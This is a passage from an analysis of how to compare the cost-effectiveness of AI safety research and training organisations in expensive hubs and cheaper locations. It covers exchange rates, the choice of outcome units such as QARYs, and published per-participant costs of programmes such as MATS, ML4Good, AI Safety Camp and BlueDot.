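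The 0.85 ratio can be defended as a comparison of the resources the two organisations use, but it mixes price levels, because it values Prague's local spending at average American prices and Berkeley's at Bay Area prices. Using Bay Area prices for both gives a ratio of 0.95, unless Prague's own price premium offsets the difference.

| Treatment of Prague's budget | Total | Cost ratio | Suitable for |
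|---|---|---|---|
| All at the market rate | $1.80 million | 0.60 | A funder's decision |
| Local part at average US prices | $2.55 million | 0.85 | A rough comparison of resources |
| Local part at Bay Area prices | $2.84 million | 0.95 | A comparison of resources with Berkeley |
| Whole budget at average US prices | $3.00 million | 1.00 | Nothing |
| Local part discounted again | $1.35 million | 0.45 | Nothing |

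Converting the whole budget at PPP removes the entire saving. It treats even computing as if it were cheaper in Prague.

The last row shows the opposite mistake, which makes Prague look better than it is. Suppose Prague argues in its proposal that a dollar goes 1.67 times as far there, so the $1.8 million is even better value than it looks. The budget already reflects low local prices, which are part of the reason Prague can employ ten people for so little. Multiplying the local part of the budget by 0.6 counts those prices a second time, and Prague then appears to break even at 4.5 outcomes instead of six. If Prague produced five, the funder would pay $360,000 for each and believe it had found a bargain. Multiplying Prague's seven outcomes by 1.67 would be the same kind of mistake, because the money produced only seven.

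### Currency risk

The market exchange rate is the right one for a funder's decision, but it changes. The euro rose from about $1.04 at the start of 2025 to about $1.17 at the end, and briefly reached $1.20 in January 2026. A $1 million grant to an organisation in Paris or Berlin would have converted to about €962,000 at the start of 2025 and €855,000 at the end, 11% less. The yen rose against the dollar and then fell back. A dollar bought about ¥157 in early January 2025, about ¥140 at its low in April, and about ¥157 again in December. An organisation in Tokyo that converted its dollars at the April low would have received about 11% fewer yen than one that converted them in January or December.

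The koruna rose with the euro, from about 24.2 to the dollar at the start of 2025 to about 20.6 at the end. Prague's CZK 23.5 million of local expenses would have cost $970,000 at the earlier rate and $1.14 million at the later one. With computing and travel unchanged, since their prices don't follow the koruna, the cost ratio would have risen from 0.55 to 0.61. With costs starting at $1.8 million, the koruna would have to rise by about 27% to remove Prague's lead, compared with a sixth if all spending were in koruna.

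Over longer periods, exchange rates can change which places are cheap. Japan's price level fell from 94% of the American level in 2020 to 63% in 2024, according to OECD data published by JILPT. Most of the fall came from the exchange rate, as the average price of a dollar rose from about ¥107 to ¥151. Judged by national price levels, Tokyo went from nearly as expensive as the United States to about as cheap as Czechia, and a recovery in the yen could reverse much of that. Japan is an extreme case. The OECD's *Comparing apples with apples* (2025) found that about half of its member countries broadly kept their relative household price levels between 2021 and 2023.

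The World Bank warns against using PPPs to judge whether currencies are under- or overvalued, so a funder cannot infer from Czechia's low price level of 0.6 that the koruna will rise.

Either the funder or the organisation bears the exchange-rate risk. If the grant is in dollars, the Prague organisation must cut spending or find more money when the koruna rises, and it keeps the gain when the koruna falls. If the funder promises koruna, the funder takes the gains and losses. The organisation can also change a year's funding into koruna as soon as it arrives, or pay a bank to fix the rate in advance, though the fees and paperwork are harder to justify for a small grant. A simpler precaution is to add a 10% reserve to the local part of the budget. For Prague that is $112,000, which would raise the cost ratio to 0.64 if the organisation had to spend all of it.

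## How the definition of an outcome changes the ranking

So far Berkeley has had ten outcomes a year and Prague seven, but we have not defined an outcome. Here we assume that these outcomes are research papers, and that each organisation also trains newcomers and advises governments. The table gives invented results for one year and divides each organisation's whole budget by one type of result at a time. The break-even point is still 60% in every row.

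| Unit | Berkeley | Prague | Cost per unit, Berkeley | Cost per unit, Prague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People trained | 50 | 50 | $60,000 | $36,000 |
| Papers | 10 | 7 | $300,000 | $257,000 |
| Placements in AI safety jobs | 15 | 9 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Years of safety work by staff | 10 | 10 | $300,000 | $180,000 |
| Quality-adjusted research years | 10 | 5.5 | $300,000 | $327,000 |
| Changes in policy | 2 | 1 | $1,500,000 | $1,800,000 |
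| Reduction in risk | unknown | unknown | – | – |

Which organisation is cheaper per outcome depends on the unit the funder chooses. The units are ordered roughly from the easiest to count to the closest to what funders want, and in this example Prague does worse on the units closer to what funders want. That pattern comes from the sceptics' assumption that work done far from a hub matters less.

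Counting people trained rewards large, cheap courses, even if no graduate ever works in the field. This measure strongly favours cheap locations, where rooms and tutors cost less, and favours online courses even more.

Papers are easy to count, but a minor workshop paper counts as much as one that changes how a company tests its models. Because researchers can write papers anywhere, counting them favours cheaper locations unless distance from collaborators slows people down a lot.

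Placements are closer to what a training programme is for, but programmes define them loosely. BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses in AI safety, reports that 25% of its graduates get impactful roles within six months. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* points out that BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role or give the number of graduates behind the percentage. A Prague programme's cost per placement depends heavily on whether graduates who move to London count. If they do, the programme pays Czech costs while its graduates can take jobs in London. If the funder wants people working in Czechia, there may be few jobs to fill. Either way, a placement is a gross outcome until someone checks who would otherwise have had the job.

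A year of safety work is an input rather than a result. Ten employees do ten years of work a year in any city, so the cost per year of work is the budget per employee. Prague therefore gets the full 40% advantage on this measure, regardless of what its staff achieve.

Counting policy changes as the outcome favours organisations with access to officials, and therefore political capitals, whether cheap or expensive. Policy changes are also rare, so a single year's count is weak evidence about either organisation. With one more success, Prague's cost per change would fall to $900,000, putting it well ahead.

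### The quality-adjusted research year

The fullest attempt to weight research by its quality is a set of models that the Center for AI Safety published in July 2023 to compare its own and other people's programmes. The unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* defines one QARY as 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning field, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. That topic is the study of how to stop deliberately misleading inputs from fooling a model. The formula for one participant in a programme is

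QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (research labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × probability of staying in AI) dt.

Scientist-equivalence is the value of an hour's work in a given job relative to a scientist's. The Center set it at 1 for scientists, 10 for professors, and 0.1 for engineers and PhD students. Ability is relative to the average machine learning researcher. Everything inside the integral can change over the 60 years after the programme starts: how much research the person does, how relevant the topic is, how productive they are relative to their peak, how much the research is discounted for coming later, and how likely they are to still work in AI. The programme's benefit is this total minus the total the same people would have produced without it.

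The simplest example is a $100,000 programme that reaches 100 researchers. It raises the average relevance of their work to safety from 0 to 0.01, which is what would happen if each started spending 1% of their time on adversarial robustness. With every other factor set to 1, each researcher produces 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 QARYs over 60 years, so the programme produces 60 QARYs, or 600 per million dollars.

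The full models give much lower totals, mainly because the Center valued research 20% less for each year it was delayed. It reasoned that young research fields grow exponentially, so people who start early have more influence on them. At that rate, 60 years of steady work are worth about 4.5 years of work done today, so the example's 60 QARYs become about 4.5.

The Center's main results were as follows.

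| Programme | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme for high school students | 4.7 |
| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | 19 |
| Funding one very able PhD student for five years | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | 140 |
| Funding one very able scientist for a year | 170 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | 340 |
| Prize contest on detecting hidden flaws in models | 390 |
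| Workshop at a leading machine learning conference | 3,300 |
| Social event at the same conference | 29,000 |

The size of the gap between undergraduate stipends and the student group depends heavily on which factors the unit of outcome includes. When the Center adjusted only for cost and number of participants, the two were almost level, at 560 QARYs per million dollars for stipends and 520 for the student group. Adding participants' chances of becoming researchers and the value of their likely jobs changed the figures to 2,600 and 470, a more than fivefold lead for stipends. Adjusting for ability and relevance raised both, to 18,000 and 2,800. Discounting and the remaining factors then cut them to 340 and 140, leaving stipends ahead by a factor of about 2.4.

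The inputs are weak, as the Center admitted. Its staff and outside practitioners supplied most of them "second-hand following a short moment of thought", and the modellers then adjusted them for consistency. The Atlas organisers were too busy to comment on theirs. One reader asked which numbers came from surveys of participants and which from the Center's own opinions. Another asked how a year's funding for one scientist produced 84 QARYs. The reply was that the Center had assumed ten times the average ability and ten times the relevance, then reduced the result slightly for time and productivity. A third looked for the tenfold ability in the published code, but every ability setting there was one.

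The figure for the social event is the hardest to believe, because it implies that a $5,200 evening caused about half a QARY per guest. A reader who reran the code noticed that it used 400 guests in one place and an average of about 312 in another. The Center didn't conclude that it should fund only parties, since they don't scale well. But a unit that ranks a party 170 times above a year of a gifted scientist's work needs better evidence.

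The models could also distort comparisons between locations. QARYs give no value to the work of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders, as the Center acknowledged, so a policy group in Brussels would get credit only for its research. A university group could score implausibly well. If the weight of 10 held for professors everywhere, the three Eastern European professors for $150,000 would count as 30 scientists, at $5,000 a year each. The weight presumably reflects the influence of professors at leading universities, and nobody has shown that it applies to professors in Prague.

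The Center doesn't seem to have published a newer version. A reader asked whether it had changed its programmes because of the results, or still relied on the method, but got no public answer. The unit now appears mostly in forum arguments. One commenter used it to estimate that AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, produced 333 QARYs per million dollars, assuming ten discounted years from each new researcher. Someone pointed out in reply that at a 20% discount rate, even an endless career is worth only five discounted years. After correcting for this and leaving out the engineers, the commenter cut the estimate to about 75.

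### How small weights reverse the result

With papers as the unit, Prague leads by 17%, but Berkeley overtakes it if a Berkeley paper is worth over 17% more on average. One researcher's choice of topic can make that difference. Suppose five of Berkeley's ten researchers work on a topic with a relevance of 10 and five on a topic with a relevance of 1, for an average of 5.5. In Prague, four work on the more relevant topic and six on the other, for an average of 4.6. If papers follow the same split, Berkeley's are worth 20% more, which is enough to put it ahead. The Center for AI Safety routinely used tenfold gaps in relevance between topics. It also warned that switching between two plausible views of relevance could change a programme's estimated impact by a factor of 1,000.

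Delay can also change the ranking. At the Center's 20% discount, Prague would lose its lead if its papers appeared about eight months later than Berkeley's, perhaps because recruiting took longer. People who think the most useful safety research must wait for more advanced models would apply a smaller discount or none, so the delay would matter less.

Salaries have less effect than quality weights because they are only part of the budget, while a quality weight multiplies every outcome. If Prague's papers were worth 10% less than the funder thought, its cost-effectiveness would fall as much as if all its staff got a 21% pay rise. Even with no salaries, payroll taxes or benefits to pay, the Prague organisation would still spend $855,000 on computing, travel and its office. Its cost ratio would then be 0.285, and Berkeley would produce more per dollar if its papers were worth about 2.5 times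 as much as Prague's, a much smaller difference than the tenfold steps in the QARY model.

Judgements of quality are also noisy. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* describes data in which a senior researcher's first ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers hardly differed on average from later ones, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two strongest performers were first rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". If the errors were independent, a comparison between two teams of ten would still be uncertain by about 0.6 points, or 11% for teams that average 5.5, which is most of the 17% that decides the ranking. Averaging would also not remove a shared bias, such as a reviewer in Berkeley thinking better of people they already know.

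A funder who thinks Prague's papers are worth twice as much as Berkeley's because their topic is neglected would see an overwhelming case for Prague, on equally thin evidence. The weights are therefore a reason to trust the ranking less, but not a reason to prefer Berkeley.

### Asking grantmakers for exchange rates

Comparing a paper with a change in the law requires an exchange rate between them. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* describes a blogger's attempt to find such rates by asking people with experience in AI safety, especially in making grants. The blogger received 61 responses and discarded 11, mostly because the respondents failed a question that tested whether they had understood the task. Because respondents controlled very different amounts of money, the survey did not use dollars as its unit of value. It used one extra technical researcher from a programme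 like MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Respondents were to assume a typical graduate, not the last person admitted.

One item on the list was $1 million for a sensible grantmaker who shared the respondent's values. From the answers, the median value of a researcher came to $125,000, though the estimates varied widely. Other medians, as commenters restated them, were:

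- A technical academic is worth five typical technical researchers.
- An AI journalist is worth 1.2 technical researchers, or 1.7 typical policy staff.
- An exceptional technical researcher is worth one and two-thirds new organisations.
- Improving US AI policy by five percentage points is worth 13 technical academics, 93 typical policy staff, or about $8.1 million.

These rates can reverse the ranking of Berkeley and Prague even when there is no dispute about quality. By the journalist's two prices, a typical policy employee is worth about 0.7 of a technical researcher. If Berkeley's ten outcomes are new technical researchers and Prague's seven are new policy staff, Prague's are worth about 4.9 researchers and cost some $364,000 per researcher, against Berkeley's $300,000. If Prague trained the researchers and Berkeley the policy staff, the cost per researcher or equivalent would be $257,000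 in Prague and about $425,000 in Berkeley. The organisation that ranks first may still not be worth funding. If a researcher is worth $125,000, neither organisation would be a good buy if all it did was add typical researchers. Berkeley, for example, would spend $3.0 million on something worth $1.25 million.

The organiser recommended using the results only as a very rough starting point. Separating policy people from technical people, or giving more weight to experienced respondents, changed the results little. A commenter who analysed the raw data found that people who valued one kind of policy work tended to value other kinds too, and the same was true of outreach and technical research. So the answers were probably not random, though they could still be wrong.

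The policy figure drew the most criticism. One commenter, who admitted to being biased, found it implausible that a 5% improvement in the policy of a government able to bind all the leading AI companies was worth only $8.1 million. Another replied that the best AI think tanks ask for $2–5 million and seem fairly influential, so the price might be about right. A third thought 5% was too vague to argue about. The survey described the improvement as moving the centre of the range of possible policies from the 50th to the 55th percentile. Each respondent judged this by their "personal definition of good outcomes", so two people could give the same price for different policies.

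Averages also hide large differences among technical researchers. A commenter familiar with MATS thought that people who fit the survey's description of an exceptional researcher could differ in impact by a factor of 10,000 or more. If that is even roughly true, an organisation's value depends mostly on whether it has one of the few people at the top. The choice between Berkeley and Prague then depends much more on where such people are easier to find, or get more done, than on rent.

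### Local groups against an online course

QARYs came up again in a dispute about where newcomers should start. In *Why not just send people to Bluedot (FBB#4)*, gergo (2025) objected to the habit of treating BlueDot's good courses as a reason to discourage local AI safety groups. gergo argued that local groups reach more people and give organisers experience. This is partly an argument about cheap locations, since most cities are not hubs.

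In the comments, Vasco asked whether local groups produced more QARYs per dollar than BlueDot. He suggested a simpler stand-in:

quality of participants' future research × years by which the programme speeds up their careers ÷ cost per participant.

He guessed that BlueDot was more selective than local groups and cost less per participant. If so, local groups would have to speed up careers much more than BlueDot does to be as cost-effective. With participants of equal quality, a group that cost twice as much per person would have to save each of them twice as much time.

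gergo answered that groups differ widely and the best might beat BlueDot, but doubted that anyone had looked rigorously. Groups run by volunteers probably do well almost by default, because they pay no wages. Funders may still prefer one large grant to BlueDot over assessing ten small groups. Vasco turned this into a correction, which divides a grant's apparent cost-effectiveness by 1 + (cost of the funder's time ÷ size of the grant). If assessing an application took $3,000 worth of staff time, the roughly $30,000 that the Serbian hub wanted would have to achieve 10% more per dollar to make up for it. For the $1.8 million Prague organisation, the correction would be under 0.2%.

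Chris, who had run a group in Australia and New Zealand and taught for BlueDot, expected the most competitive groups per dollar to be at top universities or in places such as San Francisco, London, Washington and Brussels. He clearly thought location affected results more than costs. None of the three had figures for how much either kind of programme speeds up a career, so the formula clarified their disagreement but didn't settle it.

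### When the real outcome is out of sight

Funders of AI safety ultimately want a lower risk of catastrophe. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants in the field, once suggested measuring projects in micro-dooms, each a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of catastrophe. The manager later concluded that such estimates were too hard to get right and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on qualitative judgement. If work in Berkeley prevented ten micro-dooms a year, for example, it might lower the risk from 5.000% to 4.999%, and no observation could confirm the change.

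A commenter from MATS raised the same problem in reply to *Do AI safety talent programmes work*. He argued that the reduction in risk is invisible in the near term and that near-term proxies might be highly misleading. He gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. Researchers seriously disagree about whether it has made AI safer or more dangerous. If it was harmful, a count of papers that improved it would have included harmful work as a good outcome. For comparing Berkeley and Prague, this is a worse problem than a wrong weight, because the organisation with more papers per dollar might also be doing more harm per dollar.

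Another commenter replied that any funder who assesses grants must be using some criterion, which can be complicated as long as the funder makes it clear before the assessment starts. This commenter added that someone who doesn't know what a good outcome is probably has no reason to do the work. The MATS commenter accepted these points but thought that people who expect disaster by default might reasonably fund many speculative projects for the chance of a large success.

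The reply is right that stating a criterion doesn't make a proxy accurate. But without one, a funder can pick the unit after seeing the results, and the first table includes units that favour each city. A funder could decide in advance to count papers and to choose Prague if its papers are worth at least 86% as much as Berkeley's, which is equivalent to the threshold of Berkeley's papers being worth 17% more. Reviewers who don't know which city each paper came from could then judge whether the difference is that large. They would still miss any influence that depends on who wrote a paper and whom the authors know, which is a large part of what defenders of the hubs think the higher costs pay for.

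## Published costs of training programmes and low-cost hubs

Several training programmes publish a cost per participant, or enough information to calculate one, which makes it possible to test the argument for cheaper locations against real figures. Funders make similar comparisons. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) reported in August 2026 that it had judged career programmes in Sweden, France, Estonia, Poland and elsewhere by how many high-impact career changes they could produce for their budget. Those grants were not only for AI safety.

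Published costs for AI safety programmes range from about $600 to $57,500 per participant. These figures cover anything from an online course to six months' pay, and they exclude different costs, so they have to be put on the same basis before they can be used to compare locations. Dollar amounts use the same round exchange rates as before.

### ML4Good's bootcamps

ML4Good runs free residential bootcamps of about eight days for people who want to work in AI safety, mainly in Europe and Latin America. Carolina Oliveira, then one of its two full-time employees, told Gaspar in an interview that the average bootcamp costs about €30,000. With 20 participants, that is €1,500 each. The cheapest bootcamp cost €22,000 for 20 people, or €1,100 each. The most expensive cost about €40,000, or €1,540 each for the 26 who came. ML4Good had planned for 30 people, at about €1,330 each, so the four absences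 raised the cost per person by 15%.

Bootcamp costs depend partly on location. Oliveira said that space is very expensive to rent in the UK and much cheaper in Brazil or Colombia, and she expected a planned bootcamp in Canada to cost more than usual. But the largest expense is staff (teachers, teaching assistants and sometimes a chef), followed by the venue. Some bootcamps have four assistants and some have two, depending on how experienced they are. If each assistant cost €2,000, which is a guess, using two instead of four would account for half of the €8,000 gap between the average bootcamp and the cheapest.

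Even if the whole gap came from location, the cheapest bootcamp would need at least 73% of the average bootcamp's results to match its cost per outcome. The groups are so small that one participant can determine whether it does. Someone who has worked with ML4Good wrote that a bootcamp is mostly run for its three best participants, who often have more impact than all the others together. If each of those three counts as one outcome, an average bootcamp costs €10,000 per outcome. A €22,000 bootcamp that attracted only two such people would cost €11,000 per outcome.

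The €1,500 may also leave out staff pay, since Oliveira did not say whether the average includes the two full-time salaries. ML4Good planned 12 bootcamps that year for about 240 people, at €30,000 each or €360,000 in total. If the salaries are extra and each employee costs €60,000 a year, the cost per participant is €2,000. As a rough check, Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good* (2025) records a grant of £114,504 in January 2025, enough for about four bootcamps. Good Ventures, which funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists a later grant of £709,496 over two years. Spread over 240 people a year, that is about £1,480 (roughly €1,730) each. This is probably a lower limit if ML4Good kept to 12 bootcamps a year, because it may have other income.

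According to its summer 2026 announcement, ML4Good covers tuition, accommodation and meals, but participants pay for their own travel unless they need help. A funder who leaves out these travel costs will slightly underestimate the cost of remote venues.

After the 2026 audit of 17 other talent programmes, ML4Good published an impact assessment that it had previously used in a funding application and that gives a fully loaded cost per outcome. ML4Good chose its measures of success before surveying alumni, though not before running the bootcamps. It published the survey's response rate, tried to allow for alumni who hadn't replied, and listed the weaknesses of its method. The assessment had no comparison group, but ML4Good hopes to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

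### Talos and the difference between average and marginal cost

Talos Network quotes donors €20,000 for a six-month junior placement, but its projected 2026 spending of €2.5 million and intake of about 50 fellows a year suggest a cost of about €50,000 per fellow. It reports that 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025 (70%) moved into roles that contribute directly to advanced AI policy and safety. At that rate, 50 fellows would lead to 35 people in such roles, at about €71,000 each.

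The €20,000 is the marginal cost of one more placement, once Talos has found the fellow, taught an eight-week reading group, organised a week in Brussels and persuaded a think tank or government office to take someone on. The €50,000 is an average cost that includes all of this work. If all 50 fellows took junior placements, this would cost €1 million, or 40% of the budget, but Talos places only its top fellows.

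Talos's €20,000 is a marginal cost, so it is the right figure for a donor giving that amount to a programme that will run anyway. A funder deciding whether Talos should exist should use the average cost. Comparing the €20,000 with the average cost of a programme in London would make Brussels look far cheaper than it is.

The average may overstate the cost of the original fellowship, because in 2026 Talos is also starting a programme for people with at least ten years' experience, with 12-month placements priced at €50,000 each. If ten of these placements took €500,000 of the budget and the senior fellows are not among the 50, the original fellowship would cost €40,000 per fellow and about €57,000 per relevant role. The 70% rate may also fall as the programme grows. Talos had 83 alumni in four years, about 21 a year, and now plans to train more than twice as many each year. At a rate of 50%,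 the cost per relevant role would be €100,000 on the full budget.

A low marginal cost per placement doesn't guarantee a low marginal cost per career, either. Talos has found that placements significantly increase the chance of getting a relevant job, but it doesn't state by how much. If a placement raised a fellow's chance by 20 percentage points, five placements, costing €100,000, would produce one additional career on average. At 50 points, an additional career would cost €40,000.

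### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp is a part-time online programme in which newcomers join projects run by more experienced research leads. Its organisers commissioned an outside evaluation from Arb Research. *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, published in January 2024, estimated how many participants became AI safety researchers because of the Camp.

In a survey, 4 of 24 respondents (17%) believed the Camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Another eight thought it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. Arb Research considered 17% too high, because people with strong feelings about a programme are more likely to answer such surveys. If none of the people who didn't reply had changed careers because of the Camp, the rate would be 4 out of 249, or 1.6%. Arb considered 7.9%, another of its estimates,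 the most reasonable, and settled on a range of 5–10% with 70% confidence.

The cost came from the organisers' proposals for future camps, at $60,000 to $300,000 a year. Arb assumed about 100 participants, excluding research leads, so each costs $600 to $3,000. Dividing by the share who become researchers gives the cost per new researcher:

| Yearly budget | Cost per participant | If 10% become researchers | If 5% do | If 1.6% do |
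|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $600 | $6,000 | $12,000 | $37,500 |
| $300,000 | $3,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 | $187,500 |

The published range of $6,000 to $60,000 comes from the 5% and 10% columns. The Camp's organisers have also quoted a narrower range of $12,000 to $30,000, from the two middle results. This leaves out the cheap camp with a good conversion rate and the expensive camp with a poor one. The 1.6% column applies Arb's most cautious rate to the same budgets and shows how much the result depends on people who didn't answer a survey.

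The Camp's cost per participant falls as it grows. Its ninth edition had over 130 participants and only two organisers. At that size, a $300,000 budget comes to about $2,300 per participant. That covers little of the participants' own time, and $600 per participant could hardly cover any, so they need savings, a job or a grant from somewhere else.

Arb Research tentatively concluded that creating researchers this way does slightly more good than funding a typical AI safety project. It warned that this conclusion depends heavily on a funder's views about AI safety and could change with evidence about how good the new researchers are.

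### Is the Camp 50 times cheaper than MATS?

One supporter of the Camp guessed that it was about 50 times cheaper than MATS, the mentored fellowship in Berkeley and London. The guess is relevant to the argument about location because MATS runs in the two main hubs and the Camp has no premises.

MATS's current terms give a minimum cost per fellow. *Apply by Jun. 7* (2026), an advertisement for its autumn programme, offers a stipend of $5,000 a month and computing worth $8,000 a month, from 28 September to 4 December. Over those ten weeks, the stipend comes to about $11,000 and the computing to $18,000, or $29,000 in total if fellows use their full allowance. MATS also provides housing, meals, office space and help with immigration, and pays its own staff. An organiser of the Camp once guessed that the full cost was about $50,000 per person, which still looks plausible.

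| MATS figure per fellow | Amount | Multiple of the Camp's $600–3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding one more fellow, around MATS's sixth cohort | $20,000–25,000 | 7–42 |
| Stipend and computing, autumn 2026 | $29,000 | 10–48 |
| A Camp organiser's guess at the full cost | $50,000 | 17–83 |

The figure in the top row comes from someone at MATS, who said that each additional fellow cost $20,000 to $25,000. This is a marginal cost, like Talos's €20,000, so comparing it with the Camp's average cost makes MATS look less expensive than it is. MATS could cost 50 times as much per person as the Camp, but only if the Camp spent close to its minimum. If the Camp spent $1,800 per person, the middle of its range, MATS would have to spend $90,000 per person to reach that multiple.

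Much of the difference in cost per place comes from how many hours participants work. If a Camp participant works a quarter as many hours as a full-time MATS fellow, four Camp places, costing $2,400 to $12,000 in total, would provide as many hours as one MATS place at $50,000. MATS would then cost 4 to 21 times as much per hour of participation.

The claim is even weaker when measured per outcome. MATS surveyed alumni of its 2021 to 2023 cohorts, and only 46% replied. Of those, 78% were doing alignment work, 49% as employees or interns and 29% independently. At $50,000 per fellow, that rate implies a cost of $64,000 for each graduate in the field, roughly one to eleven times the Camp's published cost per new researcher.

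That comparison favours MATS, though, because the Camp's estimate counts only people who changed direction because of it, while MATS's 78% includes people who were already heading for the field. Using the Camp's narrower range, MATS would cost 50 times as much per convert ($600,000 to $1.5 million) if it converted only 3–8% of its fellows. No published conversion rate for MATS rules this out. But MATS tries to make its fellows good researchers sooner, and converting people isn't its main aim. It accepts about 15% of applicants, some of whom have already done AI safety research.

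Holton, who worked on Arb's assessment, agreed that the two programmes' costs per researcher can't be cleanly compared. Many participants go from the Camp to MATS, so the programmes complement each other. Someone who did both would count as a success in both programmes' figures, and the real cost of training that person would be the sum of both programmes' costs.

MATS has an extension for fellows who continue their research after the main programme. In a survey about five months after the programme, MATS found that 61% of the extension's fellows were working on AI safety full time and another 22% were doing some related work. Dividing the cost of a ten-week fellowship by 61% would give $82,000 per full-time researcher, but this would understate the cost because it leaves out the months of extra support these fellows received.

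### Residences and offices in cheaper places

The residence in Blackpool and the office in Serbia mainly offer cheap space, so they come closer to isolating the effect of location. But their published costs are harder to use because they include only part of the cost of supporting a researcher.

The operators of the Blackpool residence say it is about half as expensive as London or San Francisco. If a researcher in London costs $50,000 a year to support, and half of that goes on a room, food and a desk, halving those expenses saves $12,500. The cost ratio is then 0.75, not 0.50, because the other $25,000, for things such as computing, travel and savings, stays the same.

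If ten people used the Serbian hub's $30,000 office full time for a year, the space would cost $3,000 per person, or $10,000 if only three people used it. Neither figure includes the income those people would need, so neither is the full cost of a year of research in Belgrade.

Occupancy can matter as much as prices, because a building costs nearly the same to heat and maintain whether or not its rooms are full. If costs are fixed, a half-empty residence that costs half as much as a full one of the same size in London has the same cost per resident. The main hubs have more people who might want a desk, though lower rents may draw some of them elsewhere.

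There is even less cost data to compare in Asia. ML4Good held a bootcamp in Singapore in September 2025, and one participant believed it was the organisation's first in Asia (*Experience Report ML4Good Bootcamp Singapore Sep 25*, 2025). The €30,000 average doesn't show what that bootcamp cost, and it may not have been cheap given Singapore's rents.

An organiser of AI Safety Camp, who was not neutral, once guessed that cheap hubs are a promising use of money but less cost-effective than online projects that a small team can run for many people. The organiser admitted doing no calculations, but the guess is reasonable, and it points to a confusion in the argument about cheap locations.

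### Format against location

The Camp is cheap because it is online and part-time. It would cost about the same if every participant lived in San Francisco, since it doesn't pay anyone's rent. BlueDot is a stronger example because it is based in London, one of the most expensive cities in the world. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* puts the cost of the online course at roughly £440 (about $590) per student, which is less than half of ML4Good's average cost per participant. BlueDot made 342 offers, so the course cost around £150,000 in total.

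Suppose the Berkeley and Prague organisations each offered a ten-week fellowship like MATS's. The stipend and computing costs below follow MATS's current terms, and the other Berkeley costs are invented to bring the total to $50,000. In Prague, housing and meals cost half as much, and the ratios of Prague to Berkeley costs for staff, offices and travel match those in the two organisations' budgets. The last column shows a part-time online version run from Berkeley, with no stipend or computing.

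| Cost per fellow | Berkeley, in person | Prague, in person | Berkeley, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stipend | $11,000 | $11,000 | – |
| Computing | $18,000 | $18,000 | – |
| Housing and meals | $8,000 | $4,000 | – |
| Office | $3,000 | $1,600 | – |
| Staff | $9,000 | $4,100 | $9,000 |
| Travel | $1,000 | $1,800 | – |
| **Total** | **$50,000** | **$40,500** | **$9,000** |
| **Cost ratio** | **1.00** | **0.81** | **0.18** |

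Moving the fellowship to Prague saves 19%, while moving it online and making it part-time saves 82%. The Prague saving is smaller than the 40% saving on the organisation's overall budget because the stipend and computing, which don't change with the city, make up more than half of the fellowship's cost. MATS, for example, advertises the same stipend in Berkeley and London. If the Prague organisation halved its stipend, its total cost would be $35,000 and its cost ratio 0.70, but it might lose applicants to programmes that pay more.

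Location still affects the cost of an online programme through staff pay. If the online version's staff were based in Prague, they would cost $4,100 per participant instead of $9,000, a 54% saving. That percentage is much higher than for the residential programme, but the saving in dollars is only about half as large. The programme could hire staff in Prague wherever its students lived.

The cheapest format is not necessarily the most cost-effective. The online version needs only 18% of the Berkeley fellowship's results to break even, but it also gives participants much less. *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline*, by the part-time technical training programme TARA, argues that BlueDot's online courses can't provide hands-on training in areas such as reinforcement learning and interpretability (the study of how models work internally). Programmes like MATS expect applicants to have substantial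 technical skills already. TARA had a reason to emphasise this gap because it was seeking funding to fill it, but a course that costs $590 can't replace ten weeks with a mentor.

ML4Good's history is also evidence against choosing programmes by their price per place. According to Oliveira, its founder tried hackathons, talks, online courses and a bootcamp, and found the bootcamp the most cost-effective way to get people to commit to AI safety full time. She gave no figures for the alternatives in the interview. At €1,500 a place, a bootcamp costs nearly three times as much as BlueDot's course did, so nearly three times the share of its participants would need to make that commitment for it to be as cost-effective.

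### Location on its own

The published figures, converted to dollars, are as follows.

| Programme | Place and format | Published cost | Main costs left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, 2022 | Run from London, online | $590 per student | Students' time |
| AI Safety Camp | Online, part-time | $600–3,000 per participant | Participants' time |
| ML4Good | Various countries, eight days in person | $1,270–1,770 per participant | Most travel, perhaps permanent staff |
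| Talos, junior placement | Mostly Brussels, six months | $23,000 per placement | Recruitment, training, management |
| MATS, 2026 | Berkeley and London, ten weeks in person | $29,000 per fellow | Housing, meals, office, staff |
| Talos, whole budget | Brussels, training and some placements | $57,500 per fellow | Supervision by hosts |
| Serbian hub | Serbia, free office | $30,000 in total | Users' income |
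| Blackpool residence | Blackpool, room and workspace | About half of London or San Francisco | Residents' other costs |

The costs in this table vary mostly with how long a programme lasts and whether it pays people. The table doesn't show that cheaper locations make programmes cheaper, and the cheapest programme is in London. Talos's whole budget comes to more per fellow than the $50,000 guessed for MATS, but it also pays for much longer placements and a new senior programme.

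Comparing monthly costs removes some of that difference. Talos's junior placement costs about $3,800 a month, or 77% of MATS's $5,000 monthly stipend, and MATS also provides housing and meals. Only part of the gap can be due to location, because a junior policy post differs from a technical fellowship and Brussels is not especially cheap.

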